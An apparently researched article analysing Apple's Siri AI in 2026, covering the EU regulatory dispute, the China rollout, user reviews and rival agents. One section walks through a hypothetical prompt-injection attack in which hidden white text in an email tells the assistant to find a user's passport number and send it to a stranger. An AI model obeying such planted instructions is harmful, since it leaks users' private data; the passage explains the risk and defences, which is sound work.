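These are probably two descriptions of the same proposal, and both are reasonable. If Apple had launched Siri AI in the EU on September 14, 2026, the 18 months would have ended in March 2028. Until then, Siri would have had at least some abilities that its rivals lacked. Apple calls this a phase-in because rivals would eventually get access, and the Commission calls it an exemption because Apple would not have provided equal access from the start.

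Apple and the Commission disagree about how definite the offer was. Apple says it had designed a solution, while the Commission says it never received a concrete proposal that met the law's requirements. Both could be right if Apple presented the general design without specifying what rivals would be able to do after, say, three months. The Commission's "18+" also suggests it did not consider 18 months a firm limit. The text of the proposal would help settle this, but neither side included it in its public account.

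In its headline, Apple blames the DMA for the delay, an explanation the Commission calls "incorrect". The law allows Siri AI, but as the Commission interprets it, Apple can't launch Siri AI first and give rivals equal access later, which is what Apple wanted to do. So the DMA did contribute to the delay.

Apple is also partly responsible, because it had time to prepare. The Commission named it a gatekeeper in September 2023, nine months before Apple first promised the more personal Siri and three years before it released Siri AI. In its defense, Apple struggled for most of that time to build a working assistant.

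The Commission objected to a head start because it might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market. This is plausible because an assistant can become harder to leave the longer somebody uses it. For example, Siri AI can now recall past conversations, which a user would probably lose by switching.

But refusing Apple's plan could also hurt competition. The plan was supposed to give rivals access by March 2028. If the standoff lasts past that date, rivals will be worse off than if the Commission had accepted, assuming Apple would have kept to its schedule.

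The Commission could reply that other gatekeepers would then ask for the same concession. If every new feature came with an 18-month head start, rivals would always be behind, and 18 months is a long time in AI. This is a strong argument for refusing, even if it makes Europeans wait longer for this assistant.

### What the law allows Apple to do about security

According to the Commission, the DMA lets gatekeepers such as Apple take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of their systems, provided they can justify those measures. This is hard to reconcile with Apple's claim that it would have to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access", though regulators may have been stricter in private than in their published explanation.

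For example, Apple could propose a confirmation before every payment, a record of what an assistant has done, or a procedure for cutting off a company that steals data. It would have to justify each measure and would probably struggle to defend one that applied to rivals but not to Siri. The Trusted System Agent might also be acceptable if it gave rivals equivalent features at the same time as Siri.

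The 18-month delay is harder to justify on security grounds. If rival assistants are dangerous without an intermediary, Apple can keep users safe by finishing the intermediary before it launches anything. If that took 18 months from June 2026, Apple could launch Siri AI and open the features to rivals together in December 2027. Apple would object that users shouldn't have to wait for an assistant it already considers safe, which is a fair complaint about the law's effect on users but not a security argument for the delay.

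Apple has backed down in a similar dispute before. In February 2024, it announced that it would stop EU users from running web apps from the iPhone's Home Screen. It said supporting them with other companies' browser engines would raise complex security and privacy problems. Two weeks later, after talks with the Commission, Apple kept the feature. That reversal justifies some skepticism about its opening position in this dispute, although keeping an existing feature is much easier than giving outside assistants safe access to people's email.

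The Commission can also open a specification proceeding to spell out what a gatekeeper has to do. It opened two for Apple in September 2024. One led to detailed requirements for nine iPhone connectivity features, such as letting people reply to notifications on another company's smartwatch. The Commission consulted security experts as well as Apple and outside developers.

A specification proceeding takes up to six months and cannot end in a fine. It would suit the Siri dispute because Apple would get a list of requirements instead of having its proposals rejected one by one. The Commission does not mention such a proceeding for Siri AI in its Q&A.

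### How the Commission has treated Google

In January 2026, the Commission did open a specification proceeding, also under Article 6(7), about AI assistants on Google's Android. It concerns the Android features that Google's AI services, such as Gemini, can use.

In April, the Commission sent Google its preliminary findings. Under the proposed measures, competing assistants could send an email through the user's preferred app, order food, or share a photo with friends. Siri AI is designed for similar tasks. The final decision was due in July under the six-month limit, but in late August the Commission's Q&A still described the measures as proposals.

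Given this comparison, the Commission is unlikely to have invented a special rule for Apple. The comparison also suggests that a gatekeeper can offer an assistant in the EU, as Google does with Gemini, before regulators have settled every detail of its rivals' access.

Apple could reasonably complain that Google has had the kind of head start the Commission refused to give Apple. The Commission would probably answer that it never gave Google permission for one. Google's duty applied throughout, and the proceeding specifies how to fulfill it, whereas Apple wanted regulators to agree to a delay in advance.

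Apple could have launched Siri AI in the EU and waited for the Commission to specify what rivals should get. But launching it knowing that regulators had rejected its plan would probably have weakened Apple's defense if they later considered a fine.

### The talks since June

In Apple's June 8 statement, its software chief, Craig Federighi, accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively" and said there was no timeline for bringing Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU. The EU responded the next day that it was up to Apple to make products that follow the rules, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026).

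Europeans had already waited for Apple Intelligence once. That delay ended with iOS 18.4 in spring 2025, about half a year after the US launch. This time Apple had given no date, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

On June 30, Tim Cook, then still chief executive, had a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission executive vice-president who oversees the EU's digital rules. An EU spokesperson called the conversation "constructive" and said work on the issues was continuing. Neither side said what they had agreed on, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, thought the wording suggested they had agreed on very little.

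By August, the Commission had published its own account in the Q&A, including the claim about the 18-month exemption. Lefebvre (2026) noted in *Siri AI en Europe* that this was quite different from what Apple had been saying since June. The Commission also promised to keep discussing a "safe and compliant solution" with Apple.

John Ternus became chief executive on September 1, and Apple released Siri AI two weeks later without a deal with the EU. The clearest public sign of talks under Ternus came on October 13, when Apple wrote in the small print for its new home products that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, as mobiFlip reported. In June, Apple had used the word "constructively" in a complaint about the regulators. The friendlier tone is slightly encouraging, but Apple did not describe any new proposal.

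Oliver Schwuchow of MobiFlip guesses that Siri AI will reach the EU with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027, when he also expects it to leave beta. He relies partly on how the first delay ended, which is a weak basis for a forecast because Apple has not announced a date and still needs a solution for rival assistants.

EU users are falling further behind as Apple expands Siri AI. When Apple added French, Spanish and Portuguese on October 26, AppleInsider noted that EU users were still left out. A French speaker with a recent iPhone could use Siri AI in French in Dakar but not in Paris. EU users will also miss the new Siri AI tasks in iOS 27.3.

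### Why China has a different problem

China has regulated generative AI services for the public since August 2023. Companies are responsible for keeping illegal content out of the answers, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. China also restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple had to work with local partners, Alibaba and Baidu, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026).

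Apple received initial clearance for Apple Intelligence in China in July 2026. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) also named Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's reported partners. But Apple needed further clearance before it could offer the features to consumers.

In the fall, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology updated the licenses that allow phones to connect to Chinese networks. The iPhone Duo's license, renewed on September 29, now included a filing number for the AI model on the phone. The new filings covered Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models, the language model Qwen and the image and video model Tongyi Wanxiang, according to Ma's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026), an article in China Daily.

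The filing numbers appear to contain dates. If so, Qwen's is from September 2023 and Apple's is from June 2025, both more than a year before the July clearance. The new step in the fall was probably adding the already-registered models to the phones' licenses. Tate (2026) reported the news in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* on October 14, two days before Duo pre-orders opened.

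On October 15, Cook, now executive chairman, said in an interview in Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had approval. The first features would include real-time translation, writing tools and image cleanup, but not the AI-powered Siri. ChinaTechNews, citing a Bloomberg report, says the Image Playground app and the newer version of Genmoji, which makes custom emoji, will also be missing, and that tools for generating text will be limited.

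iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) confirms that the China rollout does not include the new Siri AI. Some later reports can give the impression that it does, because Apple is adding Qwen to Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, according to TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026).

The older Siri will most likely pass some questions to Qwen, as it has long done with ChatGPT elsewhere. A user in Shanghai could then ask Siri about the Tang dynasty, but it still couldn't find a recipe in an email from her mother and add the ingredients to a list.

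Siri AI is probably harder to bring to China than to the EU because of its ties to Google. Apple refined its models using Gemini's outputs, and the most demanding requests go to Google's data centers. Apple would probably need to replace at least the largest model with a Chinese one, run it in China, and get the result approved. Siri AI already runs on Macs in the EU, so Apple mainly needs an agreement there about its rivals.

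Developers in mainland China began testing Apple Intelligence on November 4 with the first beta of iOS 27.3, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026). That was slightly later than the October start Cook had promised in Shanghai. On December 1, Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！* (2026) still gave that month as the expected date for the public release. If Apple releases iOS 27.3 in mid-December, iPhone owners in mainland China will get their first Apple Intelligence features about two years after Americans did. Apple has not given a date for Siri AI there.

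## How well does Siri AI work outside the keynote?

Most journalists and bloggers who have written about the released version of Siri AI think it works well. It answers everyday questions and is especially good at finding things in a user's email, messages and photos. It carries out commands less reliably, and some users say it has become slower at simple jobs such as pausing audio or opening a garage door.

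The evidence is informal. People tried the assistant on their own devices, chose their own requests and judged the answers themselves. Tests of personal context are hard to repeat because each person's mailbox is different. The reviews are therefore better evidence of what Siri AI can do than of how often it succeeds.

### The most detailed tests

The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on the final version of Siri AI in the week of its release. He had used the beta all summer, "growing more and more excited", and wanted to see how often Siri got things right, according to a passage quoted in *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Snell, 2026). For example, he asked for his driver's license number and what people were waiting on him for. He concluded that Siri is "*so* much better than you think".

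*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), published in late September, logs Pogue's requests over a busy 24 hours and Siri's replies. Siri did what he wanted for 12 of the first 14 requests.

| Kind of request | Requests | Worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions and directions | 4 | 3 | Siri sent him to food he couldn't reach |
| Finding personal information | 7 | 6 | Siri couldn't find a photo |
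| Acting on a picture or on text | 3 | 3 | Nothing |

That is a success rate of 86 percent, but with only 14 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 96 percent, even if the requests were a random sample. They were not random, because Pogue picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential.

In *Siri Successes and Failures*, published on October 30, the podcaster podfeet (2026) set out to collect failures as well as successes from everyday use of an iPhone, an Apple Watch and a Mac. The notes don't give a success rate, but they are the best source on what goes wrong.

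Six Colors published *iOS 27 Review* (Moren, 2026) on release day. Its examples come from months of using the beta, so the final version may behave a little differently.

### General questions

Siri AI does well on questions with a short factual answer. When Pogue and his friends couldn't remember which three old women in Greek mythology shared one eyeball, Siri correctly identified them as the Graeae and named all three.

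Siri also handled a question that needed some planning. Pogue asked how long the drive from home to Providence would take with a stop in Middletown, Connecticut. Siri gave 3 hours and 9 minutes for the first leg and 1 hour and 47 minutes for the second, added them correctly, and noted that the total didn't include time spent at the stop.

During the beta, Siri told Moren how the Red Sox had done in their last ten games and helped identify a model of IKEA curtain rod. But when he saw a skyscraper from a hill and asked through his AirPods how far away it was, he realized that Siri had plotted directions to it. He presumably wanted the straight-line distance.

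Pogue had a similar problem when he looked for food between sessions at a festival in Austin. He asked Siri for "the closest food of any kind", and it directed him to a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away, which turned out to be a vending machine inside a locked federal building. Siri may have had the distance right, but it didn't account for the building being locked.

### Finding personal information

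Testers were most impressed by Siri AI's ability to find information in their emails and reminders. While recording a video about an app called Blip, podfeet typed "did I ever donate money to support Blip". In a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 23, 2025, and a reminder to donate that podfeet had marked as completed four days later. Asked when an order of Apple's HomeView tablets would arrive, Siri gave the pickup date and a 15-minute time slot, listed the color of each device, and linked to the email.

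Siri gave Pogue his hotel loyalty number while he was at the check-in desk. He also asked which barbecue restaurant he had visited on his last trip to Austin, and Siri answered from his photos. He later looked for the picture and found it.

Siri can also interpret a messy message. Moren asked who would be at a pool party his wife had texted him about. One guest's name was ambiguous, but Siri identified the right person because the name appeared near that of the guest's partner.

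Pogue asked Siri for the photo of him with Tim Cook, and Siri said there wasn't one. Cook was not named in Pogue's photo library, so Siri apparently couldn't match the face to the name. It found the pictures once Pogue asked for photos of himself at Apple Park, the company's headquarters. That workaround is easy for someone who remembers where a picture was taken, but another user might believe the first answer and stop looking.

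None of these examples is quite as hard as "When is Mom's flight landing?", the question from Apple's 2024 demonstration. Pogue came close when he asked his watch what time his own flight was. Siri named the flight and said it was "scheduled to depart at 11:15 AM". A scheduled time can come from a confirmation email, but to answer the question about Mom's flight, Siri has to check whether the plane is late.

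### Acting on the screen and in apps

Siri AI can often act on what is on the user's screen. After a waiter used Pogue's phone to photograph him and his wife, Pogue said "Send this to Nicki" and Siri sent her the photo. Moren had a web page open that showed an upcoming flight, and Siri added the flight to his calendar when he asked.

RedShark News reports that another beta tester had Siri create a calendar event from an email on the screen in another company's app. According to a hands-on account excerpted in OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works*, parents can finally have Siri turn a list of soccer games from an email or a badly formatted flyer into calendar entries in one go.

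Results get worse when Siri has to carry out commands in other apps or devices. On long walks, podfeet uses Siri for three jobs, and all of them have become less reliable or slower since iOS 27:

- Siri usually creates a reminder to look something up at home, but sometimes it says the iPhone must be unlocked first, even though podfeet is wearing an unlocked Apple Watch.
- It usually sends a message through Telegram, a messaging app, but lately it has sometimes replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram."
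- The garage door used to start opening within a few seconds. Now Siri sometimes misses the command, and when it does hear it, it takes 5 to 10 seconds to pass it on.

These failures are frustrating because they are inconsistent. If Siri could never send a Telegram message, podfeet would stop asking and type it instead. The Telegram request also shows how a language model can fail at a task the old menu-based Siri did easily. podfeet wondered whether Siri had interpreted the request as one for a Western Union telegram.

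Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, also noticed the delay. He called Siri AI "*really* capable software now", but said it takes several seconds to pause audio, which he thinks should be instant. This is probably because the old Siri could match "pause" to a function almost immediately, while the new one has to run a language model first. Apple could fix this by sending the most common commands down a faster path.

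Requests with several steps are harder still, because one mistake can spoil the result. For example, Siri might have to find a recipe, identify the food on a market stall, work out what is missing and run the right action in a shopping app. If it gets each of these four steps right 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it completes the task about 81 percent of the time.

Siri AI may soon work better in other companies' apps. On November 4, the day after the first beta of iOS 27.3 came out, Antipov (2026) reported in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать* that Apple had opened Siri AI to all developers but that ordinary users would have to wait. Tests from September and October may therefore understate what Siri will be able to do in these apps once developers add support for it.

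### Conversations

The old Siri tended to treat every request as a new one. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compared it with the Siri AI beta for a couple of weeks and found that the new version can follow a short exchange. The tester asked Siri AI to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri AI mentioned the ones for 7:33 and 7:36, and turned them on when the tester asked it to turn on "those" too. The tester called this a clear improvement, although a couple of Apple's headline features were still disappointing.

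Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeated requests from a demonstration of the original Siri. When asked about the weekend, Siri AI showed the events already in the calendar and suggested another from a marketing email, but described that one only as "a ticketed show". The tester had to ask a follow-up question to get the details. When the tester then asked, "how about San Francisco?", Siri AI correctly interpreted this as a question about events there that weekend.

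Siri also found a podcast episode for Moren while he was driving. He knew it was about the American Revolution, but he didn't know its title or subscribe to the show. Siri said it had found one and played it when he said "Play that".

Each of these exchanges is only a few turns long, so they don't show whether Siri can keep track of a plan for half an hour while the user changes their mind, as people often expect of a chatbot. RedShark News noted that beta users on forums had complained of lost conversations and disappearing queries, so longer conversations should be tested properly.

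podfeet's attempt at a longer job went badly, though mostly because of another feature. Siri couldn't offer a way to dictate a note with pauses for thought, so it recommended Voice Control, an accessibility tool. It couldn't switch the tool on, and the resulting note included the line "Two different developers beloved".

### Can users reproduce the keynote demonstrations?

Users have completed tasks much like the simpler ones demonstrated on September 9. The table pairs each of those demonstrations with the most similar result from the tests above, plus one result from podfeet's phone call to a hotel.

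| Keynote demonstration | Most similar result | How similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Combine an email and a message to say which pies Mom wanted to make | podfeet: combined an email and a reminder to confirm a donation | Very |
| Compare a recipe with the food on a market stall and add the rest to a list in Stuff | RedShark News: turned an email in an outside app into a calendar event | Partly; no camera, and one item instead of a comparison |
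| Find a nearby restaurant Carmen had recommended, then give directions | Pogue: named a restaurant from an earlier trip | Partly; Siri didn't have to check what was nearby |
| Add several events to a calendar from the camera | OODA Loop: added a list of games from an email or flyer | Very, though in the beta |
| Show a confirmation code during a phone call | podfeet: showed a hotel confirmation number | Almost identical |

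When podfeet called a Las Vegas hotel to change a reservation, it was a surprise to see the confirmation number appear on the screen in giant letters while the phone was still ringing. The number was labeled as coming from Mail, and there was a button to have Siri read it aloud on the call.

The market stall demonstration most needs an independent test. It combines the camera, an old email and an outside app, and podfeet's trouble with Telegram suggests that the last step, using the outside app, could fail even when Siri has understood everything else.

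In *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, Jones (2026) repeated demonstrations from Apple's June event using questions about his own life. Other testers could copy this method. Companies can rehearse a demonstration with data they prepared, so an outsider's email and messages make a stricter test.

### Did iOS 27.2 make it better?

iOS 27.2 gave Siri AI more languages and a memory of past conversations, but it's not clear that it made the answers more accurate. Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, and Pandey both covered the update on the day it came out, too early for anyone to have noticed a change in reliability.

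The matching Mac update, macOS 27.2, did fix one bug that podfeet had reported to Apple. When podfeet opened an old conversation in the Siri app, windows from unrelated apps sometimes popped up, and another user could reproduce the problem. The fix doesn't affect whether Siri understands a request.

Since podfeet's notes came out only four days after the update, most of the slow commands and refusals probably happened on the earlier version. Repeating the same requests on iOS 27.2 would show whether Apple has fixed them.

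### Comparisons with ChatGPT and Gemini

During the beta, the British technology magazine Stuff twice tested Siri AI against a rival by asking both the same ten questions. The first comparison was with Gemini (*I asked Apple’s new Siri AI and Google Gemini*) and the second was with ChatGPT (*Siri AI vs ChatGPT*). The tester expected ChatGPT's results to be similar to Siri's, even though the two run on completely different models.

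This is a fair way to compare general knowledge, but ten questions are too few to separate two assistants that are both usually right. If one gets nine right and the other eight, the difference could easily be luck. Questions that any chatbot can answer also don't test Siri's main advantage, access to the user's own information. To test that fairly, someone would have to connect ChatGPT or Gemini to the same mailbox and calendar and ask both assistants to find the same things.

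Other comparisons use different tasks for each assistant, so they are more opinions about usefulness than measurements. In *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri* (MacSparky, 2026), for example, David Sparks wrote that what he does with Claude and a set of connected tools would "run circles around" Siri. He is probably right, but he set up those connections himself, which most iPhone owners will never do.

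### Mistakes that users may not notice

When Siri refuses to send a message, the user knows at once and can send it by hand. A wrong answer that sounds right is more dangerous. Moren warns that Siri AI makes the same kinds of mistakes as other chatbots, including misunderstandings and hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in fact).

Informal reviews probably undercount such mistakes. Pogue learned that the building was locked only because he walked there. He also asked Siri for the year of an acquaintance's job at CNN, and if that answer had been wrong, he might never have found out. Reviewers could catch more errors by checking every answer against the original email or web page. Siri made this easy for podfeet by linking to the order email.

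How much accuracy matters depends on the request. A success rate of 86 percent would be fine for trivia at dinner but poor for flight times, since a traveler who asked about seven flights would get about one wrong answer on average.

### Prompt injection

An attacker could cause some mistakes deliberately, using prompt injection. Suppose a stranger sends Anna an email about a parcel and includes an instruction for the assistant to find her passport number and forward it to the sender. The instruction is in white letters on a white background below the visible text, so Anna can't see it. When she asks Siri what the email is about, the model receives the instruction along with the rest of the email. If it treats the instruction as a request from Anna, it may try to carry it out.

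This is hard to prevent because a language model takes in the user's request and the email as one sequence of text. Developers can label the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, and this works much of the time. But an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through.

Anna's passport number can leak only if the assistant can read private information, reads text written by strangers, and can send information out. Siri AI meets all three conditions. It read Pogue's email to find out about his acquaintance's career, and it sent a photo to his wife after a four-word request. Sullivan pointed out that an assistant that runs errands across apps needs deep access to data that Apple had closed off for years.

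The attack on Anna might still fail. Pogue named the recipient himself, and Apple could require confirmation when a recipient's address comes from an email instead of from the user. Everyday reviews don't show whether the attack would work, because nobody was trying to trick Siri. A useful security test would be to send harmless hidden instructions to a test account, count how often Siri follows them, and repeat this after each update.

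Several defenses can limit the damage even if the model is fooled. Developers can make Siri ask before it runs a sensitive action in their apps, so Anna would get a chance to refuse. This works only if Siri asks rarely enough that she still reads the questions. Apple can also block some requests while the phone is locked. That may be why podfeet had trouble with reminders, although a reminder to look something up doesn't seem to need protection.

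Users can reduce the risk by limiting which apps Siri can read. Four days after the release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published a guide to doing this, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026). If Siri can't read an app, it can't leak that app's contents or pick up hidden instructions there. It also can't answer questions about those contents, so someone who blocks Siri from reading email loses the ability that reviewers liked most.

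Apple has already fixed one privacy bug in Siri AI. Prompt injection is harder to fix than an ordinary bug, which engineers can correct once they find the faulty code. Apple has made this broader danger its main argument against giving rival assistants the same access as Siri AI in the EU.

### Has Siri caught up?

Pogue, in a passage that Snell quotes, says that for most people Siri AI replaces most Google searches and "most ChatGPT or Claude interactions". Snell agrees that it "really works", though it is not perfect. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post written during the beta, described it as good enough to replace other chatbots for its author's everyday use, partly because calling up Siri is more convenient than opening the ChatGPT app.

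Federico Viticci, a skeptic who runs the Apple site MacStories, spent his first weeks with the beta trying to use it in place of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other long tasks. He decided that this "was the wrong approach", according to *Siri AI Beta* (2026), but found Siri much better at typical Siri jobs, such as setting several timers with one command.

By September, Viticci (2026) had warmed to Siri AI, calling it "a breath of fresh air" in *iOS and iPadOS 27*. But he still considered its models subpar and couldn't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple knowledge queries. He thought its advantages came from being built into the phone, having information about the user, and working with the apps people already have. RedShark News relayed a similar verdict from the beta, that Siri was about as good as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had been six months earlier.

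These reviewers want different things from an assistant, so they disagree less than it seems. Pogue mostly asks short questions, many about his own life, and Siri answers most of them well. Viticci wants an agent that can work on a long task, which Siri AI is not built to do. For people who use their phones as Pogue does, Siri has caught up and may be more useful than a chatbot that can't see their email.

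Both sides judge Siri mainly by its new features. People who used the old version for music, reminders and the garage door may have a different complaint, because Heer and podfeet found the new version slower or less reliable at those tasks. These people may also be the ones who use Siri most. Snell and Heer both say they have trouble remembering that it can now do more.

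## Is the iPhone an "intelligent personal hub"?

The iPhone is partly an "intelligent personal hub". It is a good place to store and search the personal information that makes an assistant useful, and iPhone sales are at a record high. But there is little evidence that people are buying iPhones for the AI, and OpenAI and Meta already offer assistants that can run errands Siri AI can't.

### What the claim means

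John Ternus's phrase is vague enough to survive almost any result. It is easier to check as five separate claims.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The phone holds the most useful personal context | Siri answers questions that an assistant connected to the user's online accounts can't | Nearly everything people ask about is in those accounts |
| It can do enough work locally | Most requests never leave the phone | Ordinary requests often need a server or run into daily limits |
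| It can reach stronger models privately | Researchers inspect the servers and find no way to read requests | A leak, or a much better model that Apple can't offer on private servers |
| It can act across apps | Siri reliably finishes tasks with several steps in popular apps | People give those tasks to other assistants or do them by hand |
| People will keep going through it to use AI | Use of Siri AI grows and lasts | People rely on assistants that work the same way on any device |

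The last claim is the most important to Apple, and it's easy to confuse with the weaker claim that people use their iPhones for AI. Suppose a woman opens Meta's assistant on her iPhone and asks it to reorder her contact lenses. The iPhone supplies the screen, the microphone and the connection, but Meta supplies the model, stores her preferences and handles the order with the shop. She could switch to a Samsung phone and lose very little, because her hub is Meta's service rather than the iPhone.

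### Apple's advantages

Apple has more than 2.5 billion devices in active use, according to *Apple's new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026). Apple (2026) says the number is at a record in every major product category and region. The total includes Macs, iPads and many phones too old for Siri AI. Even so, Apple can offer an assistant to a huge number of people through a free update, while OpenAI has to persuade each of them to sign up and connect their accounts.

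Apple also controls the operating system, so Siri can read data that other companies' apps can't. When Moren asked Siri who would be at a pool party, the answer was in a text from his wife. Apple doesn't let outside apps read the iPhone's Messages app, so an assistant connected only to his email and calendar would probably have found nothing. Podfeet's question about an old donation didn't require this access, because the answer was in an email that any assistant connected to that mailbox could have found.

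This helps someone whose family arranges everything by text message, because only Siri can read those messages. It helps less if most of a person's information is in Gmail and Google Calendar, since those accounts can be connected to almost any assistant.

Because Apple also designs the iPhone's chip, it can run some models on the phone without using server time. Herrera wrote in September that Apple had bet much of AI could run on the phone.

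Finally, Apple can buy AI technology instead of leading its development. It expects operating expenses of $20.4 billion to $20.8 billion in the December quarter, according to *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the $1 billion a year that Apple reportedly pays Google is a little over 1 percent of its annual operating expenses. If several companies sell models of similar quality, Apple can switch suppliers and keep its customers. It is already preparing to use Alibaba's Qwen in China.

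That strategy works less well if one supplier pulls far ahead or if the best models are available only in their makers' own products.

### Dependence on Google

Google is both Apple's most important AI supplier and one of its main competitors. It makes Android, the operating system on most of the world's other smartphones, and the Gemini assistant. Siri AI's hardest requests go to Google's data centers, so Apple's promise of private access to stronger models depends partly on Google's hardware.

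If the partnership ended, Apple could keep running its own models. Replacing the largest one would be harder, and Apple would have to do it while Google continued to improve Gemini.

Apple has said little about these risks. Fortune (2026) reported that in January its executives gave "canned nonanswers" when analysts asked about the Google deal and when AI spending would pay off. Rijo pointed out that in November they still had not disclosed how much of Siri AI's work runs on Google's infrastructure.

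Ternus's list of hardware for an ideal AI hub is a good argument for smartphones, but it doesn't show that the hub should be an iPhone. A Samsung or Google phone has all of that hardware, and its owner's messages and photos too. Apple needs further reasons to choose an iPhone, such as privacy or better software.

### What Dots and Muse can do

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents, assistants that can keep working on a task without new instructions at every step. Users typically give an agent access to their accounts, such as email or online shopping, which it can then use from the company's servers without needing a particular phone.

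| | Siri AI | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Apple | OpenAI | Meta |
| When it acts | Mostly when the user asks | Also on its own initiative | Also on its own initiative |
| Examples of tasks | Finding an email, adding an event, sending a message | Browsing the web, sending email, buying things | Shopping, checking bank statements |
| Reported reach | More than 2.5 billion requests a day, counting all versions of Siri | Open to $20-a-month subscribers since December 2 | More than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by October 21 |

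Suppose someone wants to visit her mom once the fare drops below $200. Apple's Notify Me feature can alert her when the price changes, but she has to buy the ticket herself. Dots can browse the web, make purchases and send email through the accounts she connects, so it could watch the fare, buy the ticket and email her mom the arrival time.

Dots launched in September for people on OpenAI's more expensive plans, and Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported its arrival on the $20 plan. No user count for Dots seems to be public. The Muse figure comes from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said Muse gained those accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about one account for every 40 people in the two countries. It's a fast start, but some account holders may have tried Muse only once.

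Bloomberg also compared Siri unfavorably with xAI's Grok. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok can all remember things, keep a task going and move it forward unprompted, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by 虎嗅网's *苹果CEO特努斯敦促加快AI研发，Siri追赶智能体竞争仍面临高管离职风险* (2026). ChatGPT and Claude can also look at a computer screen, move the cursor, click and type. Apple has no equivalent tool, although it has demonstrated a feature that finds leaked passwords, changes them and saves the new ones.

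Siri operates apps through app intents, so it can do only what developers have defined. An agent that clicks and types can try almost anything a person could do on the screen, but it can press the wrong button or get stuck when a page changes. Siri's method should therefore be more dependable where developers support it.

Prompt injection can also do more harm through an agent. When an assistant only drafts replies, the user may catch the problem before sending anything, but an agent that can spend money overnight may have spent it before she notices. Apple therefore has a good reason to move slowly. Its caution protects only the people who wait for Apple, though, because anyone who wants an agent now can connect her accounts to a competitor's.

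The investor Gene Munster thinks personal agents are the biggest risk to Apple's ecosystem. After the November earnings report, he wrote that Apple clearly didn't want to talk about them, according to Herrera. Wamsi Mohan, an analyst at Bank of America, called Siri AI "much more capable and functional today" but asked how Apple would improve it further. Herrera judged that Siri AI had lagged well behind both the leading chatbots and the new agents.

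Apple's best response may be to allow those agents on the iPhone and keep selling phones. That could work well for years, but Apple would have to give up the strong version of the hub claim.

### Could something replace the phone?

On the day of the keynote, Forrester analyst Dipanjan Chatterjee told the Associated Press that Apple needed to prepare to disrupt itself. According to the version of the AP story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, he expects people will soon stop relying on smartphones of any make as their "primary conduit to the world". He thinks Ternus has to sustain the success he inherited from Tim Cook while preparing for that change.

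This could happen in two ways. A new device could do what people now use a phone for, or agents could handle so many errands that people seldom need to open an app. Chatterjee did not say which he meant or give a date, so his forecast is hard to test.

OpenAI, working with Jony Ive, is the most prominent company trying the first route, but it had not released a product when Ternus gave his keynote. Ternus's objection, that people take in information better by eye than by ear, is a serious problem for any device without a screen. A person can compare six hotels on a screen in a few seconds, but listening to six descriptions would take minutes. If an agent booked a suitable hotel, however, the person might not need to compare them.

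A new device could also turn out to be an accessory. If people carried it alongside an iPhone and used the phone for its connection, photos and payments, the phone would still be a hub, though perhaps one running OpenAI's assistant.

Chatterjee could still be right despite strong iPhone sales, because sales of an established product can keep rising after its replacement appears. The maker of the BlackBerry reported record annual sales in 2011, nearly four years after the first iPhone went on sale. But Apple's critics can't point to a successful replacement yet, and many people have predicted the end of the smartphone before.

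### Demand for the new iPhones

On November 2, Apple reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the quarter that ended on September 26, up 12 percent from a year earlier and a record for the September quarter. *Apple Hits Record $114.5B Revenue in John Ternus' First Report as CEO* (Blake, 2026) put iPhone revenue at $57.6 billion, and Six Colors' *Apple announces record $114.5B fourth-quarter results* (2026) reported that it rose 17.5 percent. The iPhone therefore accounted for half of Apple's revenue and roughly 70 percent of its revenue growth.

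The results beat expectations. Analysts had predicted $113.5 billion, and Apple had forecast growth of 9 to 11 percent, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But growth was slower than the 16 percent Apple (2026) reported for the previous quarter, and revenue from China was more than $1 billion below analysts' estimates.

The quarter is a poor test of what Apple announced at the keynote. The iPhone 18 Pro models were on sale for only nine of its 91 days, Siri AI was out for 13, and the Duo was not on sale. Most of the revenue must have come from older phones.

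Apple doesn't publish sales for individual models, so the best sign of demand for the Duo is the delivery wait. According to Herrera, a Duo ordered in early November was expected to arrive at the end of January. AppleInsider's *Apple still can't meet iPhone Duo demand* (2026) reported that Ternus was vague about when Apple would make enough of them.

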